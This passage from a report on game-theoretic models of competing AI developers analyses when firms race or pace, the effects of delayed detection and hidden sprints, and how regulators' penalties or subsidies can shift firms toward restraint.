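|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
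| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.8, both firms would be better off if both paced, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. At a hazard of exactly 0.5 or 1, both firms racing and both firms pacing are still equilibria.

Racing and pacing can both last over a range of width (1 − g)β, which exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. When both firms pace, each loses some of its own growth but is spared some of its rival's, whereas a firm that paces alone only loses growth. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would coincide and expectations about the rival would hardly matter.

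The same pattern appears in models with quite different details. Roussel and colleagues find it when two states make a single choice. It also appears in a race game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Only unsafe play is an equilibrium when the maximum disaster risk is below 0.515, both kinds of play are equilibria when it is between 0.515 and 0.921, and only safe play is an equilibrium when it is higher. The pattern is therefore more dependable than the exact thresholds.

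Some remarks by company leaders fit the middle region. In an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, quoted in *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A firm in the middle region would answer this way, but so might a firm that prefers to race, since it loses nothing by saying so as long as nobody expects the condition to be met.

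### Slowing down without knowing what the rival will do

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader considers being the first to slow down. The hazard is zero on the threshold and rises by about 6.41 per unit of D, so that the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

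If the rival keeps racing after the leader slows down, the leader has to race too, and it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. The slowdown gives it 0.3396, while racing from the start would have given it 0.3448. This difference is small but enough to make the leader race.

If the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the slowdown is worth about 0.370 by Fudenberg and Koh's formula, and the leader should slow down. A follower races under both strategies, so the rival behaves identically in the two cases until it catches up. The leader therefore can't learn which kind of rival it faces by slowing down a little and watching. It has to form a belief about what the rival will do after catching up, which a public commitment or an agreement could inform.

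Such a commitment has to be conditional. Suppose the constant hazard is 0.8, the firms are tied on the threshold, and one of them commits to speed g forever, whatever its rival does. The rival can then race ahead and earn 1/(r − α + βg + λ), or 0.435, instead of the 0.4 it would get from pacing. If the firm instead commits to the pacing strategy, which means racing whenever it falls behind, its rival does best to pace. The rival would exploit an unconditional promise unless the hazard were at least 1.

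One-sided commitments work better in the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one company in this model can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. Fudenberg and Koh's firms would also slow down if a rival had adopted the pacing strategy, but at hazards between 0.5 and 1 in the numerical case, they would not if the rival had simply promised to be slow.

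A permanent stop would be a clearer signal than a slowdown. In the basic version of *Racing to Ruin*, firms can't restart, and the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. At some level of capability, a firm would rather stop than carry on alone, so if one firm stops there, its rival sees this and stops as well. Each firm can foresee this response, so neither goes past that level, and an endless race isn't an equilibrium when firms observe each other immediately. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down may speed up again later, and its rival may overtake it and keep going, so one firm's restraint doesn't guarantee the other's.

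### Late pauses and large leads

A joint pause that starts at distance D above the threshold lasts D/g. Profits don't grow during the pause and the danger continues, so a pause is worth less the further above the threshold it starts.

With a constant hazard of 0.8, tied firms get a payoff of 0.357 from racing at any distance above the threshold. Their payoff from pausing is 0.4 at the threshold and falls to 0.357 at a distance of about 0.05, beyond which they race. Two firms sprinting from the threshold cover this distance in about 0.1 units of time, and safety would take another 0.1 units to catch up.

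The limit also exists when pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At a hazard of 1.2, tied firms stop pausing when they are about 0.09 above the threshold. A firm this far above it races because of where it starts, and better assurances about its rival would not make it pause. It would need something else to close the gap, such as a burst of safety research or the withdrawal of dangerous models, but firms in this model can't do either. A trigger condition that waits for clear evidence of danger may therefore be met only after the firms have lost their interest in pausing.

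A leader's choice also depends on the size of its lead. With a constant hazard of 0.8, a leader on the threshold paces if its lead is no more than about 0.17 and races forever if its lead is larger. With a lead of 0.1, letting the rival catch up is worth 0.370 and racing is worth 0.357. With a lead of 0.3, letting the rival catch up is worth only 0.344, because a larger lead has to disappear before the firms can pace together. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces however large its lead is.

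This differs from Roussel and colleagues' result that a leading state can pause because it will probably win anyway. Their states compete for a single prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, so every reduction in the lead costs the leader money. The leader may therefore never stop racing, even if the follower would be willing to pace once it caught up.

When the hazard rises gradually with distance, a leader may also race first and pause later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at 0.9 and the hazard is 4.8D. The effective hazard is about 0.2018, just above the upper cutoff of 0.2, and the leader starts slightly above the threshold. It races briefly while the hazard is still low, keeping its lead, then pauses until its rival catches up. Both firms then wait for safety to advance, and pace from then on. An outsider who saw only the early race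 might conclude that the firms had failed to show restraint, although both were following their pacing strategies.

### Safety progress, hazard and patience

Fudenberg and Koh divide the effective hazard by 1 − g. A higher ratio favours pacing, because pacing is an equilibrium when the ratio is at least α − β and racing is an equilibrium when it is at most α. In the numerical case, these limits are 1 and 2.

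A higher hazard at every distance raises the ratio because it makes a race more dangerous. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. It also reduces what firms lose by pacing, because they can advance faster while safety keeps up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that when the hazard rises with distance, it rises at a constant or declining rate. Under that assumption, the smaller loss from pacing outweighs the lower danger of racing, so faster safety progress favours pacing overall.

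Raising g can also eliminate racing, depending on how the hazard begins. If the hazard jumps to 0.8 as soon as firms cross the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the cutoffs to 0.3 and 0.6, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and equals 3D. At g = 0.5, the effective hazard is about 0.51, so racing and pacing are both equilibria, and this holds for every higher g below 1. As g approaches 1, a race brings less extra capability but also takes longer to become dangerous, and the ratio levels off at 3/(r − α + β), or 1.5, which is below the limit of 2. Safety research can thus make pacing more attractive to both firms and still leave them racing because each expects the other to race. Racing from the threshold becomes harmless only when safety advances as fast as the firms can.

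Patience matters when a race gets more dangerous as it goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later dangers. When the hazard is 3D and g is 0.5, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from about 0.51 to 0.69. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the danger doesn't grow during a race, so patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

Money that a government or foundation spends on raising g is therefore most effective when the firms also have some way to change their expectations of each other. At a hazard of 3D, such spending would end an established race only if it brought safety up to the firms' full speed.

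### The threat of returning to a race

Firms can also base their decisions on the past. Under the grim trigger strategy, for example, any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent joint pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

For the profit function above, this is the same lower cutoff as before. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation has to outweigh what a cheat gains in the round before its rival can respond. Here the rival responds immediately, so a firm considering a sprint gains nothing from surprise and only has to compare joint racing with joint pacing. If rivals learn of a sprint late, the sprinter can again profit from surprise, and pacing is harder to sustain.

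The grim trigger's threat of a permanent race also has to be believable. At a constant hazard of 1.2 it isn't, because a firm that had gained a lead during the race would prefer to slow down for a while. The pacing strategy still works at that hazard because its threat is milder, with the follower racing only until it has caught up. It also lets the firms return to pacing after a mistake, provided the frontier has not gone too far, whereas under a grim trigger a single false report that a rival had sprinted would start a permanent race. Firms designing a real agreement would have good reason to prefer the milder response, since it deters sprints over a wider range of hazards and does less harm when somebody misreads the evidence.

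Threats don't necessarily produce safety, because firms can use them to sustain any arrangement that is profitable enough. In one such arrangement, one firm races while the other waits, then they swap, and anyone who breaks the pattern sets off a permanent race. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can earn more this way than by pacing if the hazard is constant, lies between the two cutoffs, and satisfies r + λ < α. Under these conditions, a firm's discounted profits grow during its own sprint even after allowing for the danger, and its rival tolerates the sprint because its own turn will come. The last condition fails in the numerical case, where r is 3 and α is 2. Although the firms are cooperating, the first sprint from the threshold immediately exposes everyone to disaster, so the fact that an agreement raises developers' profits is not evidence that it lowers the risk.

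At low hazards, no threat can make permanent joint pacing last. If firms also discount the future so heavily that r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), every equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold is a permanent race. This bound is 5 in the numerical case, so at a hazard of 0.3, r would have to be above 4.7. With r at 3, the theorem doesn't exclude more complicated patterns such as taking turns.

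Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit applies to every equilibrium from such a tie when r is greater than α and g is greater than one half. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so a firm that protects itself also protects its rival. Each firm can therefore pause and rely to some extent on its rival's self-interest to avoid danger. This option guarantees each firm a minimum payoff, so no equilibrium can be so dangerous that the firms would get less.

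### More than two firms

A third developer could stay outside an arrangement that two others would keep. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms shifts the industry from safety towards speed and raises the risk. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the worst outcome for a firm there is zero profit.

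Some of the reasoning carries over to larger groups. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops knows that each remaining rival will see it stop, and that each rival can expect the others to see if it stops too. This continues until one firm is left, which prefers to stop. The reasoning requires every firm to observe every other firm and trust them all to reason correctly, so it can fail in more ways as the number of firms grows.

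### When safety depends on capability

In this model, safety advances at the same speed whether the firms race or pause. In reality, researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that when some risky technology already exists, further development can lower risk by speeding up technical solutions and by making society richer and more willing to pay for safety. The rate of growth that minimizes risk is then typically positive and may be high.

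A small change to the numerical case shows how this would affect a pause. Suppose safety advances at 0.25 plus half the speed of the frontier. Firms can still pace at 0.5, since 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and pacing is still worth 0.4. But if they pause, safety advances at only 0.25 and takes twice as long to catch up. At a constant hazard of 0.8, the distance beyond which tied firms prefer racing to a joint pause falls from about 0.05 to 0.025, so pausing after an overshoot becomes much less attractive.

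A pause could also speed up safety research, because a firm that stops training larger models can assign its researchers and computing power to safety instead, as Gan's lab does in the year before it resumes capability research. Safety would then catch up sooner, and the firms would be willing to pause from further above the threshold. The net effect of a pause on safety research matters a great deal for a pause rule, but a model with a fixed g can't show whether the lost experience or the extra resources would matter more.

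### What the firms want

The firms count only their own profits, not the harm a disaster would do to others. In the numerical case with a hazard of 0.3, racing instead of pacing raises their combined payoff by about 0.07. Suppose a disaster would also cost outsiders K, measured in the same units, and that society discounts this loss at the firms' rate. The expected present value of the loss is Kλ/(r + λ), or about 0.09K. If nothing else changed, racing would be worse for society once K exceeded about 0.77, which is less than one firm would earn in a single unit of time at its starting profit rate. This calculation leaves out any benefit customers might get from faster development. Racing is therefore not safe or desirable just because it is the only equilibrium, and a coordination agreement between the firms would not reduce the harm to outsiders.

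The profit function may overstate the rewards of being ahead. Jason Furman, an economist interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster, which matters to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else. He thinks the best model will matter for cybersecurity and some advanced research, while most users will manage with a much less capable one. Users can also switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude, whereas social networks kept people because their friends were there. Yet he notes that the companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect if the winner took most of the market.

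If Furman is right about most users, both α and β are lower than investors assume. With α at 1.2 and β at 0.7, for example, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.6, and a hazard of 0.8 no longer supports racing. But the equilibrium depends on what the firms believe about their profits. A firm that has borrowed and built on the assumption that the winner takes most may keep racing until market results disprove that assumption.

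Money may not be the main motive, either. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, argues that the heads of the leading companies sincerely believe it would be best for the world if their own firm won, and that each doesn't trust the others with very powerful AI. He bases this on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

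In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a belief would act like an increase in both α and β, because a firm would care more about its own progress and object more to its rival's. Suppose both rise by 1, to α = 3 and β = 2. The lower cutoff stays at 0.5, since it depends on the difference between α and β, but the upper cutoff rises from 1 to 1.5. At a hazard of 1.2, racing is again an equilibrium, alongside pacing. Joint restraint remains possible despite this distrust, because each firm also gains more from slowing its rival. But an existing race becomes harder to leave, since a firm that slows down alone now gives up more.

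## What happens when rivals learn of a pause or a sprint late

The firms in the two-firm pacing model see each other's progress as it happens. Real developers often find out later, when a rival launches a product or someone leaks the news. If a firm pauses, its rival may keep racing for a while because it doesn't know, and a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* examines late news of a stop, and the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines late news of a sprint.

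### How far a race goes when firms see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until each stops. A firm that stops can't restart, because rebuilding its team and infrastructure would cost too much. It keeps earning from what it has built, though its rival's further progress can erode those profits. The danger ends once both firms have stopped.

One of the paper's examples is a contest for market share. A firm with capability x, facing a rival with capability y, earns profits in proportion to

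e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is a prize that grows with the firm's own capability, and the fraction is the share the firm wins. In this example, β is the prize's growth rate, not the harm a rival does. When the frontier is at t, the hazard rate is λ0 × e^(κt). The numbers below use β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ0 = 0.2.

A firm that goes a little further raises all its future profits at the rate β + γ × (1 − its share) and risks losing them at the hazard rate. If its rival stood still, the firm should stop when the hazard rate reaches the rate of gain. If the rival never left zero, the gain is 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), and the hazard rate reaches it at about t = 1.91. If the two firms are level, each has a share of one half and the gain is 0.8, which the hazard rate reaches at t = ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or about 3.47. In every equilibrium, the frontier ends up between these two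 points.

The race can't end before 1.91 because the last firm still racing has a rival at zero or above, so it has at least as much market share left to win as a firm whose rival never started. The race can't go past 3.47 because neither firm would continue alone from there, so either can end it by stopping. Continuing from that point would be a mistake even against a rival that had stopped, and it is worth less against one that keeps racing.

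Within these bounds, the firms either stop together at 3.47 or stop at different times before then. They can't stop together earlier, because each would gain by continuing for a while after its rival had stopped. If one firm stopped at 2, for example, the other would go on to about 2.8. With a discount rate of 0.1, in one equilibrium everyone expects a particular firm to stop first, but that firm waits until 3.47 and the other stops with it. Once γ exceeds about 1.8, the firm expected to stop first prefers to stop sooner and accept second place.

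Perfect observation limits this race but doesn't make it safe. The chance of disaster along the way is 44 percent if the frontier ends at 1.91 and 78 percent if it ends at 3.47. Most of that risk comes from competition for market share. If γ were zero, each firm's share would stay at one half whatever it did, and both bounds would fall to 1.01, where the chance of disaster is 22 percent. Doubling the hazard at every level of capability halves the upper bound to 1.73. The chance of disaster at that bound falls to 63 percent because the firms stop much sooner.

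The upper bound also depends on the danger ending when development does. If existing models stayed dangerous, only the hazard's growth would deter a firm from advancing. In the contest, the loss from that growth would never exceed 0.4, while tied firms would gain 0.8 by advancing, so there would be no upper bound. In another variant, each active firm adds to the hazard. The upper bound then depends only on the danger one firm creates by itself, because the last remaining firm would face no other danger.

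### When news of a stop is slow

Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. News arrives at a constant rate ω, so the average delay is 1/ω. When the news arrives, the firm learns that the rival has stopped but not when it stopped. Until then, the firm can't tell whether the rival is still racing or has stopped without the news having reached it yet.

*Racing to Ruin* analyzes this case using the pacing model's profit function, exp(αA_i − βA_j), and a constant hazard λ greater than α. If the firms learned of each other's moves instantly, both would stop immediately, because the danger of advancing outweighs any gain. The paper sets α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. The payoffs below are multiples of a firm's current profit rate.

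- If both firms stop now, each gets 1/r, or 10.
- If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18.
- If one stops and its rival never finds out, the firm that stopped gets 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74.

A firm that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly its rival hears about it. Until then, the rival's progress eats into its profits and the danger continues. Stopping first is better than an endless race only if the average delay is shorter than

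(λ − α + β)/(rα),

which is 15 in this example. When news is slower than that, an endless race can sustain itself. Each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, and neither can get word across soon enough to make stopping worthwhile. Stopping together at once is still an equilibrium too. Slow news therefore creates a coordination problem where instant news would have left only restraint.

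A delay of 15 is very long, since disaster strikes after one unit of time on average while the race continues. If a firm stops, its rival has only about a 6 percent chance of finding out before a disaster. That chance is enough because these firms are patient and value stopping together more than eight times as much as racing. If r rises to 1, the longest tolerable delay falls to 1.5.

A firm can tolerate a longer delay before its rival learns of its pause when the hazard is higher or the rival's progress does more harm. Both reduce the value of racing forever by more than they reduce the value of stopping first, because a firm that stops is exposed to them only until its rival finds out.

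### Why each firm wants to stop second

With delays below the limit, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time, unless a disaster ends it sooner. But the firms may keep racing for a while, because each wants the other to stop first.

Suppose the average delay is 0.01. The firm that stops first gets 9.88, while its rival gets 9.95 because it keeps adding to its capability until it learns of the stop. The firms are in a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give up first.

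The advantage of stopping second is roughly (α + β)/(rω), or 0.075 here. While both firms hold out, each loses value at a rate of about (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 per unit of time. The advantage therefore justifies a wait of only about 0.01, equal to the average delay. Halving the delay halves the advantage but doesn't change the rate of loss, so the firms hold out for about half as long.

*Racing to Ruin* proves a general version of this. When the average delay is short enough, the frontier's expected overshoot past the perfect-observation bound is at most a constant multiple of that delay in every equilibrium. The multiple can be large. In this example, the proof applies only when the average delay is below about 0.054. It limits the expected overshoot to 0.18 at a delay of 0.01, and to about 15 times the delay when delays are very short. These are worst-case figures, and the actual overshoot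 could be much smaller. The proof also assumes that the hazard has a maximum, so it doesn't cover the market-share contest, where the hazard grows without limit.

### When a rival might never stop

Up to this point, each firm knows that its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's interest. *Racing to Ruin* then introduces a type of firm that never stops. The paper calls this type "crazy", but a company might act the same way if its leaders sincerely believed that the world needed them to win, which is how Cowen describes the heads of the leading AI firms.

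Let p be the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table gives a firm's expected payoffs when the average delay is 2 and the other numbers are unchanged. A rival that is unwilling to stop races forever in every column.

| p | Firm stops now, as a willing rival does | Firm waits for news, while a willing rival stops now | Firm stops first, while a willing rival waits for news | Nobody stops |
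|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| 15% | 2.13 | 1.82 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 3.06 | 2.25 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

At 5 percent, a plan to stop together fails because each firm would do better to wait for proof that the other had stopped (1.39 against 1.20). Stopping first is worse than racing, so the only equilibrium is an endless race. This low-trust region extends up to 8.7 percent.

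At 15 percent, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop now will stop too. But if it expects the rival to wait for news, it will race, since stopping first yields 1.12 and racing yields 1.18. Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria throughout the intermediate region, from 8.7 to 17.4 percent.

If the probability p that a rival is willing to stop is 25 percent, stopping first is better than racing, so an endless race is no longer an equilibrium. Two willing firms might still each keep waiting for the other. *Racing to Ruin* gives an upper limit on the probability that they race forever. To calculate it, divide the odds at the 17.4 percent boundary by the actual odds that a rival is willing, then square the result. If p is 50 percent, the actual odds are 1 and the limit is 4.4 percent.

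These thresholds are low because stopping together is so valuable. A firm may therefore have good reason to stop even though its rival will probably continue and cause a disaster. The thresholds are a poor guide to how often the danger would end, since that requires both firms to be willing to stop. If the firms' beliefs are accurate and their types are independent, both are willing in about 2 percent of cases when p is 15 percent, and in 25 percent when p is 50 percent.

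### Two effects of faster detection

Faster detection raises the payoffs in two of the table's columns. A firm has more reason to stop first because its rival will respond sooner. But a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped also gets that proof sooner, so it loses less by waiting. This makes a plan to stop together harder to keep.

Suppose p is 8.3 percent. If the average delay is longer than 2.3, the firms might stop together or race forever. If it is between 0.56 and 2.3, they always race, because waiting for proof is too tempting and stopping first is too risky. If it is shorter than 0.56, stopping first is worthwhile and an endless race is no longer an equilibrium. An inspection system that reduced the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore remove any chance of restraint, while one that reduced it to 0.5 would make restraint much more likely.

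The table below shows how this depends on trust.

| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What happens as detection gets faster |
|---|---|
| Below 4.7% | The firms always race, however fast detection is |
| 4.7% to 6.9% | The firms always race until detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile |
| 6.9% to 11.7% | The firms can either stop together or race, then they always race, and finally stopping first becomes worthwhile |
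| Above 11.7% | The firms can either stop together or race, until stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Faster detection is harmful only in the third row, which covers a narrow range of fairly low trust. That range depends on how patient the competitors are. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, it runs from about 31 to 48 percent, and real competitors' confidence in each other could plausibly fall within it.

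If a firm can detect instantly whether its rival has stopped, it loses nothing by waiting for proof, so a firm with any doubts won't stop at the same time as its rival. Two willing firms can then be sure of ending the race only if one stops first and the other follows. An agreement with excellent monitoring might therefore have to name the firm that stops first, which competitors could find harder to negotiate than a common stopping date.

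### Hidden sprints and the deployment lag

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how long a firm can hide a sprint before pacing breaks down. They add a deployment lag of length L between building a capability internally and releasing it. In their model, only released capability earns profits, creates danger and shows rivals how far a firm has come.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival sees nothing unusual for L units of time and keeps pacing. When the racing firm releases its first faster-built model, the rival starts racing too, but by then it is (1 − g)L behind. It can't close this gap because both firms now advance at full speed.

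The constant-hazard case from the pacing model, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, shows what the sprinter gains. Let the hazard above the safety threshold be 0.8, and count from the day the sprinter's faster-built models start coming out. For the first L units of time, the rival is still releasing models that it built while pacing. During this phase, the sprinter's profits, after discounting and allowing for disaster, shrink at a rate of 2.3 per unit of time. Under joint pacing they would shrink at 2.5, so the sprinter is gaining. Once the rival's own faster-built models appear, the rate rises to 2.8 and the sprinter is losing. A longer lag prolongs the profitable phase. The sprint's total value is

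B(L) = 1/2.3 − (1/2.3 − 1/2.8) × e^(−2.3L),

while joint pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when L is about 0.35, so joint pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that.

The limit on the lag rises steeply with the hazard, from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 0.5 or below, no positive lag is short enough to sustain pacing. At 1 or above, developers can sustain pacing at any lag, because a developer wouldn't benefit from sprinting even if its rival never responded. Patience also raises the limit, because the gains from a sprint come before the losses. At a hazard of 0.8, lowering r from 3 to 2 raises the limit from 0.35 to 0.56.

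At hazards between 0.5 and 1, the threat that deters a sprint is believable, because a firm that catches its rival sprinting would want to race no matter what else the rival might be hiding. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even at hazards that ruled it out in the basic pacing model. Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium here, which requires only that no firm would gain by changing its plan at the start. Two tied firms that expect each other to race meet this requirement, because neither can lower the danger by slowing down alone.

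In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection never weakens restraint. The firms begin by pacing and know that each responds to incentives, so neither has to decide whether to stop first. This suggests that closer monitoring is more reliable for preserving restraint than for ending a race between firms that distrust each other, although neither paper tests both situations in a single model.

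### Rules that delay release but not development

A rule that delays the release of finished models but lets developers keep building stronger ones lengthens the deployment lag and might make secret sprints more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse release rules, so this is an inference from the lag model.

In the example with a hazard of 0.8, suppose the lag is 0.3 and a new rule requires every firm to wait another 0.1 before release. The value of a sprint rises from 0.396 to 0.404, above the 0.4 from pacing. The rule, meant to make each release safer, would end the firms' restraint in development.

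One reason this might not happen is that the extra time could speed up safety progress. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.55, the longest lag at which pacing could hold would rise from 0.35 to 0.58, which more than makes up for the longer wait. If g rose to 0.6, pacing could hold at any lag. A release delay is therefore more likely to weaken restraint if developers simply wait it out than if they use it to learn how to make the next model safe.

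The other reason is that rivals might find out about an AI model before its release. The formal model uses L for both the time until release and the time until a rival can see what a firm has built. Suppose instead that both firms have a release lag of 0.4, but reports on internal progress reach rivals after 0.1. A rival would then start racing 0.1 after a sprint began, and its faster-built models would appear only 0.1 after the sprinter's. The sprint would be worth B(0.1), or 0.373, which is less than the value of pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten the reporting delay is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a firm's internal work. A release rule that includes early disclosure could keep the benefits of testing without giving firms more time to hide a sprint.

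### How long real models stay internal

The leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. That figure covers only one model and leaves out the time spent training it, when a rival might also have wanted to know about it.

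Six weeks can't be compared directly with the limit of 0.35, because the model's unit of time is arbitrary. In the numerical case, the profits of two racing firms grow about 2.7-fold per unit if no disaster happens. If one unit were a year, the limit would be about 18 weeks, and a six-week lag would fall well within it. But firms would then value a dollar of next year's profit at about 5 cents today, which is unrealistically low for companies making long-term investments. The model shows why the lag matters, but it can't be used to determine whether six weeks is too long.

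Maheshwari and colleagues also stress that internal use is risky, whereas the lag model treats unreleased models as harmless. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that sprints takes on some of the danger before it earns anything from them, which should make sprinting less tempting. But its rivals and the public would share a risk they couldn't see. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that it give regulators some of the security information in confidence. Confidential reports would let a regulator respond sooner, but they would reassure a competitor only if the regulator could share some of their contents.

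Fudenberg and Koh cite the *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on the gap between internal and public capabilities. The report is a pilot assessment, covering February and March 2026, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026 and argues that the public needs more evidence about internal development. It proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share this evidence, including estimates of how much AI is speeding up their own research. Such estimates would also help to judge how much progress a deployment lag can hide, because a firm that develops twice as fast can build twice as much in the same six weeks.

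## Steering several independent firms with one rule

An adaptive speed limit works when one firm controls the technology, because holding that firm to the cap protects everyone. When several firms compete under the same rule, the right cap is not enough. The firms may keep racing even though restraint would also be stable, and one firm's caution may change what the others do. Some developers may be beyond the regulator's reach, and the others may disagree about what the evidence means.

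### A temporary penalty with a lasting effect

In the penalty game from the start of the report, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria when the penalty for racing is between 1 and 2. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 and both firms are racing, so each gets 0.5. Neither will slow down alone, because a firm that did so would get nothing.

If a regulator raises the penalty to 2.5, racing against a racing rival yields −0.5, so each firm paces regardless of what it expects the other to do. The regulator can then return the penalty to 1.5. A firm that expects its rival to keep pacing gets 5 from pacing and 4.5 from racing, so both continue to pace. The payoffs are the same as before the increase, but the firms now expect restraint from each other. The regulator can't remove the penalty, because racing yields more than pacing against a pacing rival once the penalty is below 1.

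The increase may have to last for some time. Suppose each firm estimates the probability that its rival will pace as the share of past rounds in which the rival paced. After ten rounds of racing, the higher penalty must last 11 rounds if the regulator then returns it to 1.5. It must last only three rounds if the final penalty is 1.8, but 91 if it is 1.1.

A more sceptical firm would ignore that record, since its rival had no real choice while the penalty was 2.5. If it expects the rival to start racing as soon as the penalty falls, it will race too. The regulator can reduce this risk by lowering the penalty in stages. At 1.9, a firm will keep pacing if it is only a little over 10 percent confident that its rival will too. If both keep pacing, each has seen the other hold back voluntarily, which makes it easier to reach the 30 percent confidence needed at 1.7 and the 50 percent needed at 1.5.

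The penalty works only if the firms believe that the regulator will enforce it. If a firm thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the regulator will catch and fine it, a penalty of 2.5 deters it no more than a guaranteed penalty of 1.75, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Each firm must also know that its rival faces the same penalty and be able to see whether that rival has slowed down. Otherwise it has no reason to expect its rival to show restraint when the penalty falls.

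A real penalty might have to be larger than the one in the game. The game's rounds are independent, whereas a developer that keeps racing during a temporary penalty retains the capability it gains. The fine has to exceed everything the firm expects to earn from the resulting lead, including profits after the penalty ends.

A compulsory pause can also have a lasting effect by letting safety catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example with a hazard of 1.2, two tied firms that are 0.2 above the safety threshold would rather race than wait. Stopping both for 0.4 units of time would return them to the threshold, where pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not. At a hazard of 0.8, the same pause would make pacing possible, but the firms might still resume racing if each expected the other to.

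### Policies that leave only the better equilibrium

A regulator could raise one firm's penalty above 2 to avoid relying on the firms' expectations. The rival then does best to pace too, as with a binding deposit by one firm, provided its own penalty is above 1.

There may be a cheaper way that treats both firms alike. Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, gives an example in which two players can join a project that succeeds only if both do. Joining costs c, and success is worth b, which is greater than c. A player who stays out gets −x, and the policymaker, who doesn't know x, wants both to join whenever x is above zero. The standard solution is to pay one player a subsidy of c, so that it joins regardless, and let the other follow. Heijmans instead offers each player

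s = c − b/2.

If c is 3 and b is 4, the standard scheme pays one player 3, while this one pays each of the two players 1, for a total of 2. For identical players, the total is 2c − b, which is always less than c because b is greater than c.

The smaller subsidy is enough because each player has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of x. A player who is indifferent between joining and staying out can't tell whether the other's estimate is higher or lower than its own, so it puts the chance of the other joining at one half. Joining is then worth b/2 + s − c. The subsidy makes this zero, which is also the value of staying out when x is zero. Players with extreme estimates have a best choice that doesn't depend on the other player. Players with slightly less extreme estimates can predict that choice and work out their own, and repeating this reasoning for less and less extreme estimates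 leaves only one equilibrium.

By the same logic, pacing prevails in the penalty game if it is the better choice at even odds, which requires a penalty above 1.5. If the firms have slightly different estimates of how much they would lose by racing, a lasting penalty of 1.6 could eliminate the racing equilibrium. A regulator that returned to 1.5 after a temporary increase would be exactly at the threshold.

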